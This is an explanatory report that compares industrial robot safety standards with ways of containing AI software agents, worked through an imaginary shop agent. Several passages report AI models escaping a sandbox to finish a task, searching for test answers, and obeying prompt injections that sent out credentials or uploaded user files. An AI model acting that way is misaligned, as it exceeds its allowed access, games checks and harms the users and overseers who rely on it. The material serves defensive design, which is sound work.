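# What industrial robot safety standards can teach about containing software agents

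## Robot cells and software agents: the background

Industrial robot safety is the part of machine safety that deals with programmable arms that can injure people working near them. Its main document is ISO 10218, a two-part standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reissued in a new edition in February 2025. A software agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools that read or change things in digital systems. It may send e-mail, edit files or make payments. Robot arms and software agents both act without a person approving every action, and both can do harm faster than a bystander can intervene. In 2025 and 2026, several groups of researchers proposed using ideas from robot safety to contain agents. Whether this can work depends on how robot safety works in practice, and much of that practice consists of dividing a machine into parts and making somebody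 answerable for each.

### The robot, the application and the cell

ISO splits its safety requirements into two parts because a new robot has no assigned task yet. Part 1 of *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), usually cited as ISO 10218-1, covers the robot alone, meaning the arm, its controller and the means of programming it, and treats it as "partly completed machinery". Part 2 of *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), or ISO 10218-2, covers what people build with the robot. A robot with a gripper or welding torch fixed to its wrist is a robot system. Adding the workpieces, the supporting machinery and the task program (the instructions for the robot's job) makes it a robot application, which is a complete machine with an intended use. A robot cell is that application together with the safeguards that protect people from it. The safeguards need not include a fence, and in *Warning!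 Explicit Content* (2025), Roberta Nelson Shea, who chaired the ISO working group, mentions safety scanners, light curtains and the robot's own safety functions as alternatives.

Three parties are responsible for a robot cell. The manufacturer designs and builds the robot. The integrator turns it into an application and is responsible for that design. The user, normally the employer, runs the cell and must keep it safe. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration wrote for its inspectors, requires the integrator to complete a risk assessment before the cell goes into service and give the results to the employer. These duties depend on the work a company does, not on what type of company it is. A factory that buys an arm and assembles the cell itself has become an integrator, and Nelson Shea warns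 that such buyers may not realise it. A firm that connects another company's AI model to its own payment system is in much the same position.

The 2025 edition mostly makes explicit what careful readers had to infer from the 2011 edition. By Nelson Shea's count, Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, where the older text required only a few. A safety function is a function of the control system whose failure can immediately increase risk. Both parts also add cybersecurity requirements and include most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification on people and robots sharing a workspace. Nelson Shea expects that specification to return eventually as a separate standard. The 2011 edition will probably lapse in spring 2027, but OSHA's manual still relies on the American adoption of it, so readers will see both editions' terms for some time.

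The new edition avoids the term "collaborative robot" because, according to ISO, only an application can be developed, verified and validated as collaborative. An arm that limits its own force on contact may be harmless with a foam gripper, but with a blade it will cut someone at the same force. OSHA similarly notes that small robots that look harmless, with payloads as low as 3 kg, can be used in very dangerous applications. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety at work, still uses the word "cobots", but adds that they operate within a collaborative application that includes the entire system.

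The lack of certification for a component on its own matters for AI, where people often speak of a "safe model". A robot is also a general-purpose machine; ISO defines it as a reprogrammable "multipurpose manipulator". Because a robot can do so many things, the standard leaves the safety judgement until somebody has fixed a use. ISO does not try to list every hazard, since applications of the same kind can carry different risks. In its example, a small hot metal bolt is more harmful to handle than a large box of paper tissues.

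### The order of measures and the separate safety layer

Machine safety ranks protective measures by how little they depend on people behaving well. Designers first try to remove or reduce the hazard. Integrators then add safeguards, such as guards, light curtains and safety functions, against any hazard that remains. Employers rely on instructions, training and protective equipment only for what is left after that. OSHA accordingly places most of the burden on the manufacturer and the integrator, and the rest on the employer. OSHA describes two ways of limiting contact force, which illustrate the difference between the first two ranks. A manufacturer can make the design itself safer by building an arm too light and slow to injure anyone. Or it can add a safeguard to a stronger arm by fitting torque sensors to the joints, with safety logic that slows or stops the arm, but this safeguard has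 to keep working to protect people.

The same ranking applies to an agent that must never delete customer records. Its deployer can leave out the deletion tool, put a check between the agent and that tool, or train staff to watch for deletions. A line in the agent's prompt reading "never delete customer records" is harder to place. It instructs the machine, whereas the instructions in the robot scheme's last and weakest step are for people. Its closest equivalent is therefore a line in the task program, which does not count as protection at all.

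Protection has to sit outside the task programs because engineers write those programs to get work done and change them often. OSHA describes a running program that calls another with a different speed or acceleration, which surprises workers nearby. If a task program sets the arm's speed to 200 millimetres per second and anybody's safety depends on that figure, OSHA wants a separate safety function to monitor that the arm does not exceed it. OSHA also defines a limiting device, which confines the arm to part of its possible reach, as independent of both the control program and the application programs.

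Safety functions can be independent even when they are built into the robot. ISO allows them to be part of the robot, to come from an external protective device, or to combine the two. Independence here means that a mistake in the task program leaves them intact, and that engineers design and test them more strictly than the rest of the control system, to a stated reliability.

### The parts of a software agent

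In *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides an agent into four components: model, harness, tools and environment. Credentials should be a fifth, because they determine which of the agent's requests other systems will accept.

The model takes in text and produces text, including requests to use a tool, but changes nothing by itself. The software around it is the harness, which this report calls the agent runtime. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes the harness as the loop, tools, context management and guardrails that turn a model into a working agent. If the permissions allow a request, the runtime passes it on and returns the result to the model for the next step. Tools are the services the runtime can call. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that give it access to those services, and the environment is the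 computer, network and set of accounts in which the agent operates.

Anthropic gives the example of an agent that files receipts from a business trip. The model reads each photo and picks an expense category. The runtime may hold the submission until the user confirms it. The expense software is the tool, and the agent needs a login for the company's system to accept the claim. The environment determines which folders the agent can open.

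An agent's model and runtime correspond roughly to a robot arm's controller, its tools to the gripper, and the files and messages it handles to the workpieces. Credentials resemble drive power, since the agent can't act without them, but unlike drive power, a thief can copy them and use them elsewhere. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes one way to address this in the desktop product Claude Cowork. The user's credentials stay in the host computer's key store, and the virtual machine that runs the agent's code receives only a restricted session token, which administrators can revoke without affecting the user's own login.

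Robthe cells and software agents differ most in the task program. A robot's programmer fixes the steps beforehand, and OSHA calls the resulting motion predictable as long as the workpieces and surroundings stay constant. A general-purpose agent has no such program. By Anthropic's definition, it decides for itself how to achieve what the user wants, so the steps don't exist yet when someone would assess them. The user types a request, and the model makes a plan and revises it after every result. The agent's tools may also be more general than a robot's gripper. With a command line, for example, it can run almost any program on a computer.

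The material an agent works on can also change what it does next, which a welding robot's workpiece cannot do. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read, for example an e-mail telling it to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. An agent may also look for a way around an obstacle, unlike a robot arm that meets a mechanical stop. Anthropic reports that some Claude models escaped a sandbox (a restricted area for running code) to finish a task, and that others searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Newer models are better at finding such workarounds. Anthropic warns that runtimes are built on assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve.

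Training reduces such behaviour but doesn't make the model its own safety function. On one benchmark of prompt injection, Anthropic puts the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 at about 0.1% for single attempts and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. These rates are low, but they don't guarantee that the model will resist a given attack. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at the company tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt that asked the agent to send out cloud credentials. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the legitimate user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits in the environment, on which files the agent could read and on outgoing traffic, would have stopped the attack.

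### Who has made the comparison, and who disputes it

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) makes the fullest case for borrowing from robotics. It argues that robots and AI models pose the same control problem, because both are complicated decision-makers that see only part of their surroundings and must stay within bounds over a long run of actions. It also argues that roboticists stopped trusting the main controller to do this alone and put a supervising layer outside it.

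They state the idea formally. At time *t* the system is in a state *sₜ*, which includes the conversation so far and the condition of its tools. The model picks an action *aₜ*, and the next state is

*sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, ξₜ)*

where *ξₜ* stands for whatever the model does not control, such as the user's reaction. Somebody marks out a set of safe states. An action is admissible only if it leads to a safe state for every value of *ξ* under consideration, and a guardrail in the full sense lets only admissible actions through. A classifier that flags bad outputs falls short of this, because detecting a violation does not prevent it.

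Their own system, the Grounded Observer, approximates that scheme. A second component scores each proposed reply against written rules before the user sees it. One rule requires empathy when the user seems frustrated. If the required score is 0.50, a reply that scores 0.47 passes if the rule allows a shortfall of 0.05 but fails if it allows only 0.01. A reply that scores 0.21 fails in both cases. If a reply fails, the observer can have the model try again or substitute a fallback.

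Ramnauth and colleagues say they offer no absolute formal guarantee, because nobody knows *f* or the safe set exactly and the scores come from software that can be wrong about a person. They tried the design in small talk, in home training for autistic adults and in calming upset schoolchildren. They present these cases as existence proofs and do not claim that the observer beats other methods. The cases are decent evidence that people can build and run such a layer, but thin evidence about agents that write to files and accounts, since none of the three deployments involved one. Empathy is also much harder to score objectively than whether a light curtain's beam reaches its sensor.

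*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), by Pandya, Bland and colleagues, roboticists at Carnegie Mellon and Princeton, comes closer to software agents. It defines failure by outcomes in the world instead of by wording. For a shopping assistant, failure might mean a bank balance below the user's monthly cost of living, and the safety margin is the distance to that line. Say the balance is $2,000, the line is $1,500, and the agent has placed a $700 order that it cannot cancel. The margin today is $500, but the agent can now do no better than end up at $1,300, which is $200 below the line. The state is therefore already unsafe, even though the balance is still above the line. The paper's filter learns to estimate the lowest margin the agent would reach if it acted as well as possible from then on, and overrides the agent's action when that estimate turns negative.

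In simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance, the filter recognised danger more accurately than guardrails trained on text labels, with no loss in task performance. Pandya and colleagues also show why blocking an action can be the wrong response, since a car whose steering is blocked still hits the obstacle. However, someone must define in advance what counts as failure and supply a simulator in which the filter can learn the consequences of actions. A company is unlikely to have either for its live e-mail and accounts.

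Both groups draw more on control theory, the mathematics of keeping a changing system within bounds, than on ISO 10218. The robot cell's simpler separation rule appears in engineering advice for agents, with a model in place of the task program. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026), which concerns agents that operate laboratory instruments, advises against relying on the agent to enforce physical safety boundaries. If the instrument's firmware or control library does not enforce them, the people who write the agent's tools should build validation and operating limits into those tools.

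In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026), a researcher at Oxford, argues that industrial standards assume engineers can map an arm's path and then bound the risk with a cage or a laser tripwire. Barez writes about robots that run on AI models, and claims that no cage fits behaviour that emerges in real time. This objection seems too strong, because a fence contains the arm whatever the program does, even if nobody can predict its path. But a fence works only if danger depends on location, and Barez's objection is stronger here. Tilting a kettle is the same movement whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Likewise, the same call to an e-mail tool can deliver a newsletter or leak a contract. Barez's objection is to relying on a cage alone, since the article also calls for safety layers that do not depend on the AI being right, including zones that a robot's arms cannot enter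 and a physical emergency brake.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or a similar procedure that halts them in a safe state. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that the kill-switch metaphor hides hard questions, such as who may press the switch and what counts as a safe state for an agent halfway through a job.

### Three questions for each safeguard

This comparison is loose, so it should be tested with the three questions below, which were written for this reference and do not come from ISO or the researchers above. If the answer to any of them is no, the digital measure may still be useful, but its designer cannot cite the robot safeguard's record as evidence and has to justify the measure another way.

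Robot safeguards measure quantities such as distance, speed and force, which may not have equivalents in a digital system. Payments per hour is roughly comparable to speed, but there is no obvious distance between an agent and the person it might harm. A safeguard can also measure something real and still miss the danger. Claude Cowork's network filter let the agent contact Anthropic's own servers, because the product cannot work otherwise. Anthropic then learned of an attack in which a planted file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. The agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account at the permitted address. The filter correctly identified the destination as permitted, but it did not check which account would receive the files.

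A limit should be enforced by something the agent cannot alter. A robot arm cannot edit its safety controller, but an agent with a command line may be able to edit the file that holds its permissions. An agent can also use persuasion to get around a limit. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to enforce the sandbox, and Anthropic concedes that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get a command run outside it. The first version of Cowork had no component with the authority to grant an exception. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets the same requirement for shutdown and override mechanisms, which should operate outside the agent's reasoning loop and must be protected from tampering by the agent.

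The ISO standard's assumptions about people and surroundings may not hold for software agents. The standard is written for workplaces that keep the public out, where the people near the robot are working adults. It covers intended use and misuse that an integrator can reasonably foresee, but it had no cybersecurity requirements to address deliberate attackers until 2025. A software agent that reads incoming mail or the open web regularly takes in material from strangers, some of it written to influence the agent.

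## Deciding what the agent is for and what could go wrong

Safety work on a robot cell begins with a written risk assessment. It records what the cell is for, what people will do near it, how each task could hurt someone, and which measures protect them. Decisions such as where to put a fence or how reliable a light curtain must be depend on this document. A company can write a risk assessment for a software agent using much of the same method with little change. The rating scale needs more adjustment, and the assumption about who is nearby fails for an agent that reads email from strangers.

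### From intended use to a list of hazards

OSHA describes the assessment in seven steps:

1. Define the intended use and the space in which the robot will move.
2. List the tasks that people will perform in or near the cell.
3. List the hazards of each task.
4. Estimate the risk for each pairing of task and hazard.
5. Choose measures against each risk, and check that they are reliable enough for it.
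6. Have every member of the team review the ratings and measures, and settle any disagreement.
7. Sign the document, train the workers, watch the work in progress, and revise the assessment if a measure proves ineffective.

OSHA wants the team to consider unusual sequences, cleaning, repair, emergencies and any misuse it can reasonably expect, as well as normal work, when it defines the intended use. IFA (2017), the occupational safety institute of the German Social Accident Insurance, sorts the limits of a machine into space, time and use. Its example is a guillotine that cuts stacks of paper. The space limits leave room for an operator to load and unload by hand. The use limits restrict the machine to paper and similar materials and to one operator, although other people may be standing close by. The time limit is about 20 years. Worn parts may take longer to stop, so the guillotine has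 to detect when its stopping time has grown too long.

In this scheme, tasks are things people do, and the list includes tasks done by people who don't work with the robot. If a cell stands under a ceiling lamp, OSHA puts changing the lamp on the list. The accident record supports making the list this broad. OSHA cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many robot accidents happened during installation, programming, testing or maintenance rather than normal operation. In one case, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor sent the signal to resume, and the arm struck the worker. A team that listed only the robot's own job would have missed this hazard.

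The risk estimate limits the choice of measures. For any risk initially rated medium or higher, OSHA wants the main protection to be a design change or a safeguard, not warnings or instructions. Nobody should do a hazardous task until the team has approved the assessment and the employer has trained the workers on it. If a measure fails or people stop following it, the work should stop until the team has corrected the assessment and the employer has retrained the workers.

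An assessment also applies to only one installation. Two robots of the same model in the same plant need separate assessments, because they may handle different parts, or one may stand next to a wall and the other next to a walkway. *Towards safety4.0* (Bdiwi, Al Naser and colleagues, 2022) points out that any change to the process, product or layout requires a new search for hazards. The company may even have to repeat the whole procedure for the CE mark, which declares that a machine meets EU safety rules. The paper describes this as almost unworkable for factories that constantly change their products and layouts. An agent's tasks change far more often than a factory's products and layouts do.

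### How the risk graph sets a required level

Some measures, such as a light curtain that stops the arm, depend on the control system. For these, the team must also decide how reliable the safety function has to be. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related parts of machine controls, grades reliability in performance levels from a (lowest) to e (highest), each tied to a range of failure rates. The team finds the required level with a decision tree called the risk graph, which has three parameters with two values each.

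Severity is slight (S1) if the injury normally heals and serious (S2) if it normally does not, or if it is fatal. As a rule of thumb, the guide to the 2023 edition of the standard from DGUV, the German accident insurance body to which IFA belongs, counts an injury as serious if it keeps someone off work for more than two days. Exposure is frequent (F2) if people reach into the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes or spend more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time there. Otherwise it is seldom (F1). Avoidance is rated P1 if a person could escape the hazard or limit the harm under certain conditions, and P2 if they could hardly do either.

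| Severity and exposure | Avoidable (P1) | Hardly avoidable (P2) |
|---|---|---|
| Slight, seldom (S1, F1) | a | b |
| Slight, frequent (S1, F2) | b | c |
| Serious, seldom (S2, F1) | c | d |
| Serious, frequent (S2, F2) | d | e |

The rating in the table starts at a and rises two letters if the injury is serious, one if exposure is frequent, and one if the hazard can hardly be avoided. Severity therefore counts as much as exposure and avoidability combined.

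Avoidance is the hardest of the three to judge, so the 2023 edition includes a method for grading it. The team grades five factors from A (favourable) to C (unfavourable), including the time available to escape, the room to move away and the chance of noticing the danger. A single C, or three Bs, points to P2. For the time available to escape, less than one second is graded C and three seconds or more is graded A.

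The team rates each hazard as if the safety function being assessed did not exist. It may count other technical measures that work independently, such as a fixed guard. When it judges whether a person could avoid the hazard, it cannot rely on the controls, because these can fail. IFA gives the example of rollers that cannot draw in a hand when they turn in their normal direction. The team has to assume that a control fault could reverse them.

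The team may lower the required level by one letter if it can show that a hazardous event is improbable. The evidence can be reliability data or a good accident record on comparable machines with the same safeguards. But the lowered level must not be below the one those machines already have, since their safeguards may be the reason for the good record.

On the guillotine, the clamping bar can break bones and the moving knife can sever a hand (S2). Operators reach under both all day (F2), and both drop too fast to dodge (P2). The required level is therefore e. Accidents on such machines are rare, but the machines already have safety functions at level e, so IFA does not lower the requirement. The knife at rest could also cut someone, but it needs no safety function because the designers linked it mechanically to the clamping bar, which covers the blade whenever it is in its top position.

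### The online shop's agent

We can apply the same steps to an imaginary online shop. Its agent reads customer e-mail, edits a customer database and issues refunds, which average €40. The shop's own developer built the agent by connecting a general-purpose model to the mailbox, the database and a payment service.

The space limits are the mailbox, the database and the payment account. The intended use is handling mail about existing orders, which excludes the supplier invoices and job applications that reach the same address. Foreseeable misuse includes customers exaggerating a complaint and employees using the agent as a handy way to tidy up the whole database. The time limits should state which version of the model the assessment covers and when the agent's credentials expire.

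The task list is again organized by who does each task. Customers write in, support staff check what the agent did, the developer changes its prompt and tools, and an accountant reconciles the refunds. As with the ceiling lamp, the list also needs to include work that isn't about the agent but can still affect it. Suppose the mail connection fails for three days and a technician repairs it. The agent then receives three days of complaints at once, including some that staff have already settled by telephone, and pays those customers a second time. A list of the agent's own tasks would have left out the mail repair.

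Two of the resulting hazards show how the ratings work. In the first, the agent deletes customer records that the shop has not backed up separately. The loss is permanent, so severity is serious. The agent works in the database all day, so exposure is frequent. A deletion finishes before anyone can react, so it is hardly avoidable. Together, these ratings give a required level of e.

The other hazard is a wrong refund. The loss, about €40, is slight, and exposure is again frequent. The harm is to some extent avoidable because the accountant can find the mistake in the daily figures and the shop can ask for the money back. These ratings give a required level of b.

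These letters are an analogy, since engineers devised the graph for bodily injuries and not for losses such as a missing address list. In the shop's assessment, e and b rank the two hazards and help the shop decide where to put its effort. They aren't based on accident experience, as the letters on a guillotine are, so a shop that advertised a "level e" deletion guard would be claiming a failure rate it had never demonstrated.

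All three parameters also behave differently for an agent. Exposure hardly distinguishes one agent from another, because any agent that handles more than four e-mails an hour passes the threshold of once every 15 minutes, and few companies would build one to handle fewer. Avoidance has the same problem if the team reads it literally. A payment call and a deletion each take less than a second, so DGUV's time factor would put both hazards at P2 and raise the wrong refund to c. The graph would then rate every hazard of a busy agent c or e, depending only on its severity.

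To rate the refund at b, the shop has to measure how long it has to notice and undo the effect, rather than how long it has to prevent it. This seems defensible, since the official definition of avoidance includes limiting the harm, but it changes the method, and the shop should record that in the assessment. The shop also has to be able to get the money back. If customers seldom return money sent to them by mistake, the right rating is c.

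The severity is slight only for a single wrong refund. In the risk graph, severity refers to the injury from one hazardous event, but an agent that misunderstands one instruction could issue 500 wrong refunds, which would cost €20,000 at €40 each. The rating of b therefore holds only if something independent of the agent limits how many refunds it can issue before someone checks them.

The rule against relying on the controls carries over well. The shop can't call the deletion avoidable because the model usually refuses strange requests, since the model's judgement is part of what may fail, like the direction of the rollers. An independent backup can lower the rating. If the shop keeps a copy that the agent cannot reach, it can restore lost records within hours, so the severity drops to slight and the required level falls from e to c or lower. That is probably cheaper than building a very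 reliable guard around the deletion tool. OSHA's rule about identical robots also makes sense for software, because two shops can install the same agent with the same settings and the one without a backup will face a much more serious hazard.

### Strangers and open-ended requests

ISO 10218 was written for robots in workplaces that keep the public out, so it doesn't cover service robots or consumer products. An integrator could not cite it for a robot that hands parcels to shoppers. The shop's agent is closer to that robot than to a welding arm, because anyone with an e-mail address can send it something to work on.

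The motives of strangers matter more than their number. Workers near a robot don't want it to hit them. They may defeat an interlock to save time, and IFA tells designers to expect this, but they bear the risk themselves. Someone who sends the shop a deceptive e-mail profits if it works, while the shop and its other customers bear the loss, and the sender will keep trying variations. A year without fraud is weak evidence about next week if someone has just published a trick that works, so the shop should not apply the discount for improbable events to any hazard that an outsider can trigger on purpose.

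Another difficulty is that no team could list every task in advance, because the shop's agent receives its tasks as sentences while it is running. A customer may ask it to merge two accounts, change the name on an invoice, or erase everything the shop knows about her. Privacy law may entitle her to that erasure, even though it has the same effect as the worst hazard on the shop's list.

A company can narrow the deployment even if it cannot narrow the model, as integrators do with a general-purpose robot arm. What an agent can do in a given deployment depends on its tools and credentials, so the team can list the agent's possible effects without predicting every request. The shop's agent can read a message, change a field, delete a record or pay a refund. Whatever a customer writes, the agent can only do some combination of these four things or nothing, and a team can assess all four in an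 afternoon.

This reply works for the shop, but if the developer adds a command line or a web browser to the tools, the list of effects becomes almost as open as the list of requests. Even the effects on a short list can be harmful, since the same change of address can correct a typing error or send a parcel to a thief. Narrowing also removes what many companies want from a general-purpose agent, which is not having to decide in advance what it will do. A company that insists on full generality cannot complete the first step of the robot procedure, so it has no basis for the later steps.

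Robotics offers a partial compromise for work that varies. Bdiwi and colleagues divide cooperation between people and robots into four levels, from the lowest, where people enter the cell only in situations such as emergencies, to the highest, where a person may guide the arm by hand. Each level has a fixed set of operating modes, and each mode has its own safety functions. A state machine, a program that is always in exactly one of a list of defined states, moves the cell between modes when it receives specified signals. The process can then vary from hour to hour, while the integrator assesses a limited number of modes.

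The shop could copy this by giving its agent one mode for reading mail, with no write access, and separate modes for editing and for refunds, each with its own credentials. The agent runtime would have to switch modes on a fixed condition, such as a match between the order number in an e-mail and the sender's account. If the model chose the mode, a deceptive e-mail could cause it to choose the wrong one. Bdiwi and colleagues illustrate their scheme with a single use case, which shows that the idea is feasible for robots but provides little evidence of how much assessment work it saves.

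### Who does the integrator's job

A risk assessment needs an owner. The three roles in robot safety have fairly clear counterparts among the companies that supply and use agents.

| Robot role | Duty at this step | Counterpart for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Supplies the robot with the information needed for safe use | Model developer |
| Integrator | Assesses the complete application before it enters service and hands over the results | Deployer, who connects the model to tools and credentials |
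| User, normally the employer | Reviews the assessment, trains staff and keeps the cell in the condition assessed | Business customer that runs the agent |

The imaginary shop is both deployer and business customer, because it built the agent itself. The people who send it e-mail do not appear in the table and have no duties. They are closest to the public that ISO keeps out of the workplace.

The arrangement is weakest when a company buys its agent ready-made. Suppose a software company sells the shop a customer-service agent, and an employee connects it to the shop's database and payment account on a settings page. The model developer has tested the model without knowing about the shop. The software company has tested its product on demonstration accounts and doesn't know that the shop's records have no backup. The employee reads a list of permissions and accepts it. Each may have acted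 reasonably, but nobody has done the integrator's job of assessing this model with these tools and these records.

The shop has become the integrator by the logic of the robot standards, since the agent could not harm the shop's records or money until the employee granted it access. This is uncomfortable, because the shop probably knows the least about how such agents fail. For robot buyers who similarly lack expertise, OSHA advises writing the safety requirements into the contract and verifying them on site before accepting the robot. The employer should also have the integrator explain the risk assessment to the staff, or explain it itself.

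A shop could likewise ask the software company for its list of tasks and hazards, then add the ones that only the shop knows about. OSHA recommends a team led by someone who understands both the operation and the method, with members who know the work firsthand, all of whom sign the result. The shop's team would include a support employee who knows what customers write and the accountant who would notice a wrong refund. The software company's list can't replace this work because hazards depend on where a system is used, which is also why one robot's assessment can't serve for an identical robot beside the walkway.

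### What European law covers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace the Machinery Directive of 2006 on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The part most relevant to agents is its list of products that a manufacturer may not certify alone. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that an outside body must assess for conformity. Four are familiar workshop hazards, such as vehicle lifts. The other two are safety components whose behaviour evolves fully or partially through machine learning, and machinery with such systems built in. Both categories apply only when the learning system ensures a safety function. The regulation does not mention artificial intelligence by name, but the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being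 updated* explains that the wording covers AI-based machine-safety systems.

A camera system that uses machine learning to recognise people, and stops a robot when it detects someone, could therefore need outside assessment. A robot that uses machine learning only to plan its welds, behind an ordinary light curtain, would not fall into these two categories. The strictest procedure applies to machine learning that people rely on for protection.

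This distinction is useful for agents, even though the shop's agent is not a machine. If the shop asks a second AI model to watch the first and block bad deletions, the second model is the part that most needs an independent check. A few lines of fixed code that refuse every deletion call would be much easier to assess.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission still has to write these requirements, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers may rely on those prepared under the AI Act. EUROGIP notes that the Machinery Regulation's general health and safety requirements apply in full in the meantime. For up to a year and a half before the detailed AI requirements apply, manufacturers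 may therefore need outside assessment of safety systems that learn.

The amendment also clarifies that an AI system performs a safety function under the AI Act only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems meant only for user assistance, service efficiency, automation or convenience do not qualify, which excludes the shop's agent. Because the test depends on the provider's stated purpose, a company could put an agent in charge of something dangerous and still describe it as automation. A robot integrator has less freedom because it must also consider foreseeable misuse.

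Official work on standards for agents is at an early stage in Europe. The European Union has amended the AI Act to ease its burden, and gives the delayed preparation of standards as one reason. The Act's rules for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The amendment mentions agents once, in the list of codes that assessment bodies use to specify which technologies they want to be authorised for. "Agentic AI" appears there under a code for emerging technologies that no other code covers. An assessment body can therefore apply for authority to examine high-risk agents, but the code does not specify which hazards to look for or what levels of reliability to require.

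## Limiting what the agent can reach

After the risk assessment, the integrator works out how much of the robot's reach the application needs and blocks off the rest. The arm then can't hurt anyone in the blocked-off area, whatever its program does. A deployer can similarly limit a software agent with isolation, network rules and narrow credentials. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute all disclosed that agents under test had acted on real outside systems, which provides new evidence of how such limits fail.

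### Four spaces in a robot cell

Engineers distinguish four spaces around a robot. OSHA defines the maximum space as the volume that all the robot's parts can sweep through, including the tool, the workpiece and any attachments. Limiting devices reduce this to the restricted space. The operating space is the part of the restricted space that the robot uses while running its program. The safeguarded space is the area that guards enclose or sensors monitor. It must contain the restricted space but not necessarily the whole maximum space, so a fence can stand closer to the robot than the arm could reach without limiting devices.

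The maximum space covers the whole arm, not only the gripper. In one accident listed by OSHA, a worker entered the cell during automatic operation, and the back end of the arm pinned the worker against a "safety pole". OSHA gives the pole's poor position as a possible cause, because it created a place where the arm could crush someone.

The restricted space extends past the point where the limiting device triggers, to where the arm comes to rest. Suppose an arm with its gripper and workpiece can reach 2.5 metres, and a sensor triggers a stop at 1.6 metres. If the loaded arm can travel another 0.2 metres before it stops, the restricted space extends to 1.8 metres.

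### Limiting devices and the fence

The simplest limiting device is a mechanical stop, a steel block or pin that a joint runs into. It works even if all the electronics have failed, but it has to withstand a loaded arm at full speed, and someone has to move it with a wrench. An electro-mechanical limit uses a switch or travel sensor on the joint to trigger a stop at a set position. With safety-rated software limits, a safety function compares the arm's measured position with stored limits and stops the arm if it crosses one, so no hardware is needed at the boundary. These limits can apply to each joint's angle or to a volume of space.

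Dynamic limits change while the robot works. If an arm serves two loading stations, the limit can keep it away from the left station while a worker loads parts there, then keep it away from the right one instead. OSHA notes that the interlocking logic and the robot program may redefine the restricted space in this way. The program may request the change, but the safety function should allow it only when a sensor confirms that the worker has moved away.

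Like other safeguards, all these devices work outside the task program, because an error that sends the arm off course could also disable a limit written into that program.

Software limits are harder to check than physical ones, and this drawback matters for agents. Anyone walking past a robot can see a steel block, but OSHA warns that built-in safety functions are not visible, so someone has to open the safety configuration on a display to check them. OSHA mentions checksums (short codes computed from the settings) as a quick way to tell whether anyone has changed the settings since the last inspection.

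A fence marks the edge of the safeguarded space and keeps people out. Limiting devices, rather than the fence, normally contain the arm, since a heavy robot could break through wire mesh. The fence stands outside the space the arm can still reach, unless engineers have built it strongly enough to stop the arm.

The fence also needs clearance, since a programmer may have to stand inside while the robot has power. ISO 13854, the general standard on crushing hazards, sets the minimum gap at 500 mm for a person's whole body and 100 mm for a hand. In the example above, the fence would stand at least 2.3 metres from the robot's centre, which is still within the arm's full reach. Without the limiting device, it would have to stand at least 3 metres away. These gaps only address crushing, and other rules, such as those on reaching through mesh, may require more room.

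### The spaces of the shop's agent

The developer of the online shop's agent can define the same spaces by listing everything the agent could do with its current logins and network connection, whether or not anyone wants it to. Suppose the developer set the agent up in a hurry on an office computer, with the administrator logins already stored there.

| | Maximum space | Restricted space | Operating space |
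|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | All mail, including job applications and supplier invoices; sending to any address; changing the forwarding rules | The folder for order mail; replies to customers on file | Today's order mail and the replies to it |
| Database | Every table, including deletion, and the backup | Reading customer and order records; editing contact details | The records of customers who wrote today |
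| Payment service | Payments to any account; the shop's own bank details | Refunds to the original card, up to the price of the order | The refunds due today |
| Network | Any address on the internet | The mail server, the database, the payment service and the model provider | The same four |
| Office computer | The developer's files and stored passwords; the agent runtime's settings | One temporary folder | Photos that customers attached today |

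Everything in the first column that is not also in the second should be removed. The mail server has to sort job applications and supplier invoices into folders that the agent's login cannot open. The payment key should allow refunds only to the card that paid for the order. Someone who sends a deceptive e-mail might still get an undeserved refund, but could no longer get the shop's money sent to a new account.

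The agent should also lose its permission to delete, and staff can handle the few customers who want the shop to erase their data. This removes most of the hazard that the risk assessment rated e. An agent that can edit contact details could still overwrite every address with a blank, so the shop needs a backup that the agent can't reach.

Something outside the agent has to enforce each of these limits. The shop could run its agent in a sandbox on a separate virtual machine, which would put the developer's files and the runtime's settings out of reach. A firewall outside the sandbox would hold the list of addresses the agent may contact (the allow-list) and block connections to all others. The payment service would check each request against the permissions of the key sent with it.

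A key that lacks a permission is the closest thing here to a mechanical stop, because the payment service rejects any request that needs that permission, whatever has gone wrong at the shop. The allow-list is more like a software limit, which is easy to change and hard to see. The separate modes for reading, editing and refunds would work as dynamic limits. Digital limits have one advantage over the robot's, because a refused connection has no stopping distance.

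The safeguarded space is harder to translate to software. A robot cell can keep everybody out while the arm moves, but the shop's agent has to send mail and money to people outside the shop. The nearest equivalent is the set of systems the shop controls, where staff can see what the agent did and reverse it, but an e-mail leaves those systems as soon as the agent sends it.

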